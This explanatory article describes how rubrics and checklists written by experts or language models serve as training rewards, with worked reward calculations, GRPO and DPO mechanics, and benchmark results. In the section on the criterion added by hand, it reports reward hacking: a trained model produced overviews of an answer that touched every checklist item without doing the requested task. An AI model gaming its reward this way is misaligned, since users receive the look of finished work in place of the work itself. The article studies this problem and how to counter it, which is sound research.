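# Rubrics written by language models and rubrics written by experts as training rewards

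## What is a prompt-specific rubric, and who can write one?

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, which a grader checks one at a time. Teachers have marked essays this way for decades, and since 2025 AI developers have also used rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt-specific rubric is used to grade answers to only one question, or "prompt". Researchers often call a rubric a checklist when every item is a yes/no question. An expert in the field or another language model can write the rubric.

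Reinforcement learning creates the need for such lists. In this kind of training, a model (the policy) produces answers, receives a number for each one (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a maths answer with the known result or running code against its tests. No such program exists for a question about chest pain or a request for a legal memo, because many different answers would be good, and an accurate answer may still leave out a warning the reader needs.

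Developers already had ways to score answers without a rubric. They could train a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to give each answer a score. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these scores tend to depend too much on length and formatting. Developers could also ask a language model for a mark out of ten, but that leaves the standard behind the mark unstated, whereas a rubric puts it in writing. Fitting the rubric to the question also seems to matter. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic rubric for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the resulting model did worse than models trained on question-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the requirements and typical errors that a generic rubric misses.

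### From criteria to a reward

Each item on the list is a criterion, and each criterion has a weight, a number for how much it counts. A judge, in training nearly always a language model, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

or, in symbols, r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

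Suppose a tenant asks for an email to the landlord about a broken boiler. The rubric might have three criteria: the email says there is no heating or hot water (weight 5), it offers times when a plumber can come (weight 3), and it stays under 150 words (weight 1). A short email that reports the lack of heating and hot water but offers no times meets the first and third criteria. Its reward is (5 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 6/9, or about 0.67.

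Dividing by the total keeps rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. The formula also covers tasks that have an automatic check. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a right-or-wrong test is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1.

The weights are based on little more than judgement. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, uses 5, 3 and 1.

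Some rubrics also subtract points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that only positive points count toward the denominator and that any result below 0 counts as 0. If the boiler rubric had a fourth criterion, "threatens to stop paying rent", worth −4 points, an email that met the first, third and fourth criteria would score (6 − 4) / 9, or 2/9.

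The judge can also read the whole rubric at once and return a single mark, instead of summing the scores for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, and it avoids having to choose numerical weights. However, nobody can see afterwards which criterion affected the mark.

### Why a true criterion can teach nothing

The usual algorithm for training a policy on rubric rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a version of an older method, PPO, that needs less computation. PPO uses a second large network to estimate the policy's expected reward. GRPO instead has the policy write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers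 with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage therefore depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a high reward has no effect if every answer in the group receives it.

Take four emails to the landlord, all of which report the fault:

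| Email | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Reward without criterion 1 | Advantage without criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 6/9 | −0.63 | 1/4 | −0.63 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 9/9 | +1.26 | 4/4 | +1.26 |
| C | 1 | 5/9 | −1.26 | 0/4 | −1.26 |
| D | 1, 2 | 8/9 | +0.63 | 3/4 | +0.63 |

The average reward is 7/9, so training pushes the policy towards B and D and away from A and C. The last two columns leave out the first criterion. This changes the rewards considerably, but the ranking and the advantages stay the same. The policy therefore learns nothing from the first criterion, even though it is correct and has the largest weight. Raising its weight to 500 would not help, because it would still add the same amount to all four emails. A criterion that all four fail also has no effect on the advantages.

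In practice, a criterion often has no effect on how answers are ranked. *RuACT* (2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, examined 122,768 cases from the GRPO training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. Each case was one criterion applied to one group of answers. Every answer met the criterion in 35.69% of cases and none did in 25.19%, so the criterion did not affect the ranking in 60.88% of cases.

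These criteria were not necessarily bad. Where every answer passed, a separate judge with a finer scale still found differences in quality in 71% of cases, so the yes/no question was often too coarse. That judge was also a language model, not an expert. Where every answer failed, the researchers added the criterion to the question in a test of 100 cases. The share of answers that met it rose from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the model could meet the criterion but hardly ever did so unprompted.

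A fixed rubric also becomes less useful for training as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups in which all the answers got the same total score, and found that almost all of them arose because the policy had learned to meet every criterion in the rubric. A criterion that every answer meets is still useful as a safeguard, because if the policy starts to leave the boiler out of its emails, some emails in the group will fail criterion 1 and it will help distinguish between answers again. But to teach the policy something, a rubric writer has to anticipate what that particular policy gets wrong, which is a different skill from knowing what a good answer looks like.

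### Writing the rubric and applying it

Writing the criteria and deciding whether an answer meets them are separate jobs. In the survey *The Rules of the Game*, Liu, Jin and colleagues describe the rubric as the standard and the judge as whoever applies it. A person or a model can do either job.

| | A person applies it | A model applies it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes the rubric** | A teacher marks essays with her own marking scheme | HealthBench: physicians wrote the criteria, a model grades the answers |
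| **A model writes the rubric** | A teacher has a chatbot draft the scheme, then marks by hand | *Rubrics as Rewards*: one model writes the criteria, another grades |

Training all but rules out having people apply the rubrics (the left-hand column). The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 questions with 7.5 criteria each on average, and the model they were training wrote 16 answers per question. Checking every criterion separately would take about 2.4 million verdicts for one pass through the data. A person can write a rubric once and reuse it throughout training, but no person could apply it to that many answers. So even when experts write the rubrics, a language model does the grading.

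Most comparisons between human and model writers therefore keep the judge the same and change only the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had the same judges pick the better of two answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had generated, and with a rubric written by people, so any difference in the results comes from the rubric. The size of that difference may depend on the judge, since a vague criterion may harm a weak judge's decisions much more than a strong one's.

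### What the writer gets to see

"Model-written" covers several quite different procedures, depending on the material in front of the model:

- **The question alone.** This is the cheapest input. The resulting criteria may do little more than repeat the question's own instructions.
- **A reference answer**, from an expert or a strong model. It can supply facts and conclusions that the question does not contain.
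- **Sample answers** of varying quality, or a pair of which people preferred one. These let the writer look for what separates good answers from bad. Some methods use the policy's own latest answers.
- **Seed criteria**, meaning a few criteria or whole rubrics from experts that the model can imitate. Tkachenko and colleagues also mention experts' loose notes and their critiques of particular answers as possible inputs.

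It helps to show rubric writers several sample answers because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a criterion affects training only if the answers differ on it. A writer who sees only one answer can't tell which criteria will separate the answers, and may write rubrics that Liu and colleagues call "correct but vacuous".

Human writers also differ in what they see. The annotators for Zhang and colleagues saw only the instruction, so that they would not tailor the criteria to the answers. Some rubrics are written by people and models together. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, gives these mixed procedures their own category, such as when a model drafts and experts revise.

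### Three measures of a rubric's worth

Claims that a model-written rubric is "as good as" an expert's can rest on three quite different measurements.

One measure is how well the rubric matches an expert's criteria. Zhang and colleagues compute rubric recall, the share of the expert's criteria that the model-written rubric also contains. If the expert has five criteria and the model's rubric covers three of them, recall is 0.6. They also compute the hallucination rate, the share of the model's criteria that match nothing on the expert's list. That name is a little harsh, since a sound criterion that the expert forgot would also count. Tkachenko and colleagues instead compare the results the rubrics produce. They score answers from eight models with both rubrics and calculate how closely the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

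Preference accuracy can be measured without an expert rubric. It is the share of preference pairs (two answers to the same question, one of which people judged better) in which the rubric gives the preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing would get 50%.

The last measure, and the one developers ultimately care about, is the quality of the trained policy. Researchers train the same model twice with the same recipe, once on each kind of rubric, and grade both models on new questions. This is the most expensive measure, and the result may hold only for that policy and that judge. The final grading often relies on expert-written rubrics itself.

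Which model writes better rubrics can depend on the measure. Tkachenko and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained to write rubrics, OpenRubrics and QSRG, giving each only the question. OpenRubrics did better on preference pairs, with 57.5% against 52.9%, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly. QSRG agreed more closely with expert rubrics on three of four benchmarks, including HealthBench, where it reached 0.172 against 0.119.

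*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate source of reward need not train a better model, which is a reason to treat preference accuracy and policy quality separately. If the rewards for a policy's answers barely differ, the policy learns slowly, even when the rewards rank the answers correctly. The same source of reward can therefore work for one policy but not for another. GRPO presumably reduces the slowdown, because it divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges small differences, but it cannot learn from a set of answers that all receive the same reward.

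### From grading to training

Rubrics came from educational assessment and were first used with language models to steer and test them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used written principles to guide a model's feedback on other answers, but applied the same principles to every prompt. In 2023 G-Eval and MT-Bench helped establish language models as graders. In 2024 Rule Based Rewards turned written rules directly into rewards, mainly for safe behaviour, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). HealthBench followed in May 2025, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to Chen and colleagues. Two papers in July 2025 then used model-written, prompt-specific rubrics as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had a model write each rubric from a reference answer and trained with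 GRPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write checklists from the user's instruction and sample answers, without a reference answer. They trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

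## How does a language model turn a reference answer into a rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues wanted rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, fields where experts had written very few. The questions came with reference answers, so the researchers gave a language model each question with its answer and asked it to identify what a grader should look for. Much of the content of such a rubric is already in the answer. The model picks out the parts that matter, ranks them and rewrites each one so that a judge can check it.

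### From an answer to a list

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. It should be based on expert knowledge of the facts, reasoning and conclusions that a correct answer needs. It should cover many aspects of quality, including style and safety, and name likely mistakes. It should show which criteria matter most. A judge should be able to apply each criterion without looking anything up or knowing the field.

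The reference answer supplies the expert knowledge, and the prompt for the rubric writer deals with the other requirements. It asks for 7 to 20 items, depending on how complex the question is. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and the description starts with one of four labels:

| Label | What it covers | Weight from the rubric writer | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
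| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 or 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 or 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes or omissions typical of this question | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

When Gunjal and colleagues computed rewards as a weighted sum, they ignored the numbers the rubric writer had assigned and gave every criterion with the same label the same weight.

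A criterion such as "names the right scan" would fail the last requirement, because the judge would have to know which scan is right. One example in the prompt instead specifies that the answer should identify a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive one for stones in the ureter. A small, cheap model can check that. But a judge that only has to find the name of a scan is unlikely to check whether it is the right scan.

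The prompt describes the reference answer as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive" and instructs the model to use it only as guidance. The model can therefore add criteria of its own, and sometimes it has to. For one question about a woman with jaundice, the whole reference answer is "Abdominal ultrasound", yet the rubric has ten criteria. Most of them must have come from the question and the model's medical knowledge.

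OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical dataset, which has 20,166 questions, about half of which ask for a diagnosis. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote the rubrics for the 20,625 science questions. In both datasets, the average rubric has barely more than the minimum of seven criteria. In the medical dataset, 31% of the criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write weak pitfalls, since writing a good one requires knowing how answers usually go wrong.

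### The bicarbonate example

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. His blood pH is 7.05, and his base deficit, a measure of how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre.

The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. It then explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, because rapid correction can be harmful, and recommends about 150 mEq. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria. The last column of the table shows how an invented answer might score on them.

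| Criterion, in paraphrase | Label | Weight in training | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | No |
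| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. The answer meets both Essential criteria and one Important criterion and avoids the pitfall, so it earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.6. Its reward is 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68.

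GPT-4o originally wrote the pitfall as "does not mention" the risks, with a weight of −1. Gunjal and colleagues explain that pitfalls are worded positively in training, so an answer gains points by avoiding the mistake. If the original wording had been given a positive weight, a judge that read it literally would have rewarded answers for leaving the warning out. The new weights also make the warning nearly as important as the dose, whereas in GPT-4o's weights it counted for a fifth as much.

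### What the rubric inherits

If a second answer is the same as the first but recommends 250 mEq, it fails the dose criterion, and its reward drops to 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49.

The reference's dose of 150 mEq is defensible. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for sodium bicarbonate gives a range of about 2 to 5 mEq per kilogram over four to eight hours, depending on how severe the acidosis is, which is 130 to 325 mEq for a 65 kg man. The reference's dose is near the bottom of this range, even though the reference describes the acidosis as severe.

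Other formulas for the dose also exist. *Sodium Bicarbonate Dosage* (2023), a guide on the website Drugs.com, multiplies the base deficit by weight and by 0.2, which would give 520 mEq for this patient. Its other formula starts from the bicarbonate level in the blood and would give about 618 mEq. An answer that used either formula and then recommended 250 mEq would fail both Essential criteria. Its reward would be 1.6 / 5.3, or 0.30, less than half the first answer's reward.

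Doctors don't agree on a single dose in practice. *Incidence and management of metabolic acidosis with sodium bicarbonate in the ICU* covers 18 intensive care units in Australia, Japan and Taiwan. Among patients who got bicarbonate early, the median dose over the first 24 hours was 110 mEq, and the dose did not correlate with body weight or the severity of the acidosis. The study included anyone with a pH below 7.3, so many of the patients were probably less ill than the man in the example. Even so, a grader probably shouldn't treat 150 mEq as the only right answer.

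The reference answer mentioned 150 mEq as "a prudent approach", but the rubric required it for a valid answer. If several sampled answers differ only in the dose, the dose alone determines which of them GRPO reinforces. A single mark for the whole answer might reduce this effect, but the judge would still see the dose labelled as Essential.

In this case the policy would at worst learn to prefer one acceptable dose over others. A wrong reference would do more harm. Suppose someone had typed 1,500 mEq instead of 150 in the reference, and the rubric writer had copied the number into the Essential criterion. An answer with the dangerous dose would score 0.19 higher than an otherwise identical answer with the safe one, and training would push the policy towards the dangerous dose. A capable rubric writer might detect the error, but the prompt presents the reference as the ideal answer.

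It is less clear how much such errors harm a trained policy. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and showed that statistical signals could identify which defect was present. As a next experiment, it suggests training on clean and corrupted rubrics and comparing the resulting policies. A single typing error among 20,000 questions would presumably have little effect, but an outdated guideline that shaped hundreds of reference answers would be more worrying, because all the resulting rubrics would push the policy in the same direction.

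The problem with the dose is an example of a more general one. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) deals with virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a given piece of clothing, and many different pictures would be acceptable. The paper argues that in such cases, criteria based on a single reference are either so specific that they penalise other valid outputs or too generic to be much use. It proposes counting visible errors instead.

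For the bicarbonate question, a criterion that accepted any dose from 130 to 325 mEq would be better. But the reference doesn't contain that range, so the model writing the rubric would have to get it from its training or look it up. Tkachenko and colleagues instruct their model not to add criteria that are too specific to one way of solving the task. That instruction can help only if the model can identify other acceptable solutions.

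### Do judges benefit from the reference?

Despite these problems, Gunjal and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with rubrics made from a reference. They tested this on 3,027 HealthBench questions for which licensed clinicians had vetted an ideal answer. OpenAI's o3 made a worse copy of each answer. It planned how to spoil the answer, then rewrote it and listed the passages it had added or cut. It might remove a safety warning or the timing of a dose, replace specific advice with generalities, or add outdated medical information. Manual screening kept only copies that were clearly worse in at least one respect but still coherent and free of dangerous advice.

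Judges of several sizes then gave both versions a score from 1 to 10, and Gunjal and colleagues counted how often the original scored higher. The judges did worst with no rubric, better with a rubric written without the reference, and best with one written from it. Rubrics helped the smaller judges most.

So a reference adds something that a prompt-only rubric lacks, but the test was unusually favourable to rubrics made from one. The judge was supposed to prefer the clinician-approved answer, which was apparently also the reference given to the rubric writer. If that answer includes advice to go to hospital when a baby's fever passes a certain temperature, the rubric will probably include this advice too, and a copy of the answer without it will fail the criterion. The test also couldn't reveal a problem like the one with the bicarbonate dose, because no pair compared the reference with a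 different answer that was just as good.

The clinicians' answers may not have been excellent either. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on the benchmark's own expert-written rubrics, so they gave their rubric writer these answers as examples, not as ideal answers. Presumably a doctor writing a reply leaves out things that a doctor writing a checklist would remember. A rubric made from the reply can miss them too, unless the model adds them.

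For some questions, the reference may matter more than the list of criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams and graded the answers. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When the researchers removed the official answer as well, the grading became unreliable and the scores went up. The sample was small, and exam questions probably have a narrower range of good answers than questions from patients. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked slightly better in training than grading directly against the reference.

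### Who wrote the reference?

If a doctor wrote the reference answer, calling the rubric "model-written" is a little misleading. The doctor chose the diagnosis, the dose and the warnings, and the model turned them into a list of criteria. This saves the doctor from writing and weighting the criteria, but someone still has to answer the question. A developer with 20,000 new medical questions and no answers would need either many doctors to write them or another source of answers.

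When an expert doesn't write the reference answer, a stronger model usually does. Gunjal and colleagues describe reference answers as the work of "experts or stronger LLMs", and their datasets draw on several earlier collections. One comes from the project behind *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), which used GPT-4o to compare a model's answers with a known correct answer and mark them true or false. This kind of check can catch a wrong diagnosis, but it is much less reliable for catching errors in the surrounding explanation, which the rubric writer also draws criteria from.

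When a stronger model writes the reference, the rubric reflects that model's answer, and possibly no expert has checked either. Training then resembles distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), except that here the student receives only scores and never sees the teacher's answers. References cost less to produce this way, but where the teacher is wrong, the student can be rewarded for making the same mistake.

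*QUBRIC* (2026) shows the rubric writer an answer from the teacher model and a weaker one from the policy. The rubric's critical criteria cover whatever the teacher does better and anything both answers contain, on the theory that shared content is probably essential. A misconception that both models share can therefore become a critical criterion.

Using several teacher answers reveals some of these problems. In an example from *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two of four teacher answers used proof by induction and the other two used direct computation, and the rubric writer recorded the split. If it had been given only one of the induction proofs, it might have required induction and penalised direct computation, which the teacher used just as often.

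### Documents as references

Some methods use papers and reports written by experts in place of reference answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) starts from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model analyses each document's main contribution, central concepts and technical depth, then writes questions and their rubrics together. Each rubric points to a specific passage, but the question and rubric must make sense to someone who doesn't have the document. A final stage discards examples that fail any of its checks. Since the questions come from the document, it should contain the answers, but they may not be questions anyone would ask.

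*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a model to extract a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution from a scientific paper, and trains a policy to write a research plan for reaching the goal. A paper usually describes the approach its authors took, so a rubric that follows it too closely could penalise a different plan that would also have worked.

Documents also make it easier to trace a bad criterion to its source. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trains models to write long answers without making up facts. When there is a reference text, each point in the rubric comes with supporting evidence from it, so anyone who doubts a criterion can check. But the source has to be complete. For questions about people's lives, the researchers used whole Wikipedia articles because shortened versions often lacked important biographical facts.

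### Finding errors in the reference

Traceable evidence won't help if the source is wrong. One way to find such errors is to have several models attempt the task independently and compare their answers with the reference. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with spreadsheet tasks. The rubric writer saw how the official solution differed from the original workbook. Models from three families then attempted 259 tasks, and the researchers used these attempts to find and repair faulty criteria. They repaired 20 rubrics that had seemed fine when checked against a single attempt.

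AI agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged the official solution to be wrong in 11 cases. The repairs were concentrated on tasks where the models disagreed with the rubric, so this doesn't mean that most official solutions are wrong. The agents considered 11 of the repairs improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. In at least one harmful case, the repaired rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

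## How does a language model write a checklist without a reference answer?

Most requests to a chatbot, such as a request for an email to a particular landlord, come without a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 such requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a language model write a checklist for each one. They then used the checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

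The paper defines an answer as acceptable if and only if every question on the checklist gets a yes. The checklist therefore has to cover most of what matters, and each item has to follow from the request. Items should also be objective and deal with one aspect at a time, so they are easier to check. The paper stresses this because undeserved rewards often do more damage in reinforcement learning than missed ones.

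### Two ways to write the list

In the direct method, a model reads the request and turns it into questions. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a later training method that works this way, prompts the model to write an "exhaustive" checklist, leave out questions that aren't essential to a completely correct answer, and put the most important ones first. Suppose a tenant asks for an email to the landlord that reports the broken boiler, offers times for a plumber and stays under 150 words. The model would probably turn those three demands into three questions, and an email could pass all of them and still be rude or confusing.

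The candidate-based method starts by collecting answers that are likely to fail, because Viswanathan and colleagues treat a requirement as anything whose absence makes an answer fail. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters respond to the request. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their responses and writes a checklist of all the ways they could go wrong. For example, the smallest model might address the email to the plumber, a mistake that a checklist writer who saw only the request would be unlikely to anticipate.

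The checklist writer also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. One WildChat user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the way fire officers command an incident. In the checklist for this question, explaining the effect got a weight of 100 and covering several effects got 80. Logical flow got 90, while conciseness and the absence of irrelevant information got 75 each. The three items about presentation therefore total 240, against 180 for the two about content.

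The WildChat checklists may not have been made entirely without reference answers. A footnote implies that they drew on "ground truth or output from other models", which could refer to the sample answers. But *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements published checklist methods, lists a reference answer as an input to both RLCF methods and offers a separate version without one. Any such reference presumably came not from an expert but from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which the researchers used elsewhere to write "ground truth" answers.

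### Comparing the lists

Viswanathan and colleagues generated both kinds of checklist for the 500 instructions in InFoBench, a benchmark for following detailed instructions. GPT-4o rated all the checklists with the method behind each one hidden. The researchers also rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

| | Direct, rated by GPT-4o | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | Direct, rated by people | Candidate-based, rated by people |
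|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (items follow from the request) | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Objectivity | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Atomicity (one aspect per item) | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

People and GPT-4o both preferred the candidate-based lists overall, but people rated them as more comprehensive and GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive.

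The differences in comprehensiveness could be due to chance. If each list either passed or failed, as the round numbers suggest, 41 lists passed against 37 in the human ratings, and 324 against 346 in GPT-4o's.

The instructions also differed. The direct method may suit a long instruction with many demands because it can copy every demand, while a list built from failures may leave out whatever all the sample answers got right. The direct method could then score higher on the full benchmark but lower on the 50 easier instructions. GPT-4o's ratings for those 50 would help test this, but the paper gives only GPT-4o's overall figures.

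GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of checklists. It gave both methods almost full marks for atomicity, where human raters found the largest difference between them. Neither set of ratings is enough to determine which method covers more.

Comparing the lists with criteria written by people would have tested coverage more directly. Such criteria already existed for these instructions, and Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report 2,500 of them in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* Viswanathan and colleagues did not report how many of these criteria each method recovered.

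The wording of the prompt matters too. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists from the instruction in six ways and tried them with eight judges, but none of the six was consistently best. One prompt told GPT-4o to consider possible answers, so that the checklist could include items such as whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 m. The model then supplies its own reference answer, and any factual error it makes can end up on the list. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, six of the eight did worst without a checklist.

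### From checklists to training pairs

To turn the checklists into training data, Viswanathan and colleagues had the policy write two answers to each WildChat request. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, now acting as the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the 25 scores. When they used only 5 scores per item, the trained model did about as well on two benchmarks, but its gains on a third were less consistent.

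Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as counting letters. For checklist items like these, a model writes a short Python program, such as one that searches the answer for Arabic characters. The researchers prompt it to write code only if the program can check the item exactly, and to decline about 95% of the time. The program scores the item 0 or 100, and the researchers average that score with the judge's.

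A request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish illustrates why the method uses both a program and a judge with a checklist to score answers. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The program gave both answers 100, and so did the judge when it had no checklist. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

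The answer with the higher weighted average of item scores counts as the better of the two. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, because a model learns little from two nearly equal answers. Whether pairs are selected by item scores or overall scores probably matters little, since both rules worked about equally well when the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. Performance fell sharply under either rule when they discarded 90%.

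The remaining pairs go into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO makes the better ("chosen") answer more likely relative to the worse ("rejected") one, and it uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a baseline. For each answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy. Training then minimises

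loss = −log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy close to the starting model. At the start, both Δs are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy becomes twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the Δs is then log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. As the difference grows, the pair has less and less influence on the policy.

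In GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers during training and the judge keeps grading them. RLCF is offline, so the judge grades a fixed set of answers before DPO begins, and the policy learns from those. If the policy develops a flaw during training, the judge doesn't grade the new answers and can't penalise it. RLCF also uses the checklist score only to choose the preferred answer in each pair. Once a pair has passed the filter, scores of 90 and 30 have the same effect as scores of 90 and 80.

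### The criterion added by hand

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Asked for a 16-week history course, such a model might describe what a good course would contain. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist, and the checklist may omit the obvious requirement that the model do the task.

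After seeing how the model exploited the other criteria, they wrote one criterion themselves and added it to every checklist, so even the "model-written" checklists contain one human-written item. This criterion requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and to match the context in tone. It has the maximum weight of 100.

### Checklists against reward models

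The researchers trained the same starting model with DPO on the same source of requests but varied how they picked the preferred answer. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model meets explicit constraints. The FollowBench column shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, and their scores are win rates against GPT-4.

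| What picked the chosen answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
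| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the candidate-based checklists improved all five scores. The judge without a checklist is the most informative comparison because it used the same 72-billion-parameter model, a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 scores. Training with that judge lowered the policy's scores on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. Using a large model as the grader therefore can't explain the gains. The verification programs can't explain them either, because the checklists still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without the programs.

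Copying the large model didn't work either. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers, its InFoBench score dropped to 73.5.

Despite the paper's title, reward models did better on general requests. Skywork beat the checklists by half a point on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Both reward models also beat the checklists on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, where Skywork scored 41.5, ArmoRM 38.1 and the checklists 37.1. A checklist is built from a request's requirements, so it may help less when there are few of them.

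*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) may remedy this weakness. It weights each item by how well the item separates the sampled answers, instead of fixing the weights in advance. With Qwen3-8B, this method improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, more than reward models that give one overall score did.

The checklists helped most with FollowBench's content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation in an answer about interest rates. Training with checklists raised the share of these cases in which the model met every constraint from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that checklists teach the model to attend to the whole instruction.

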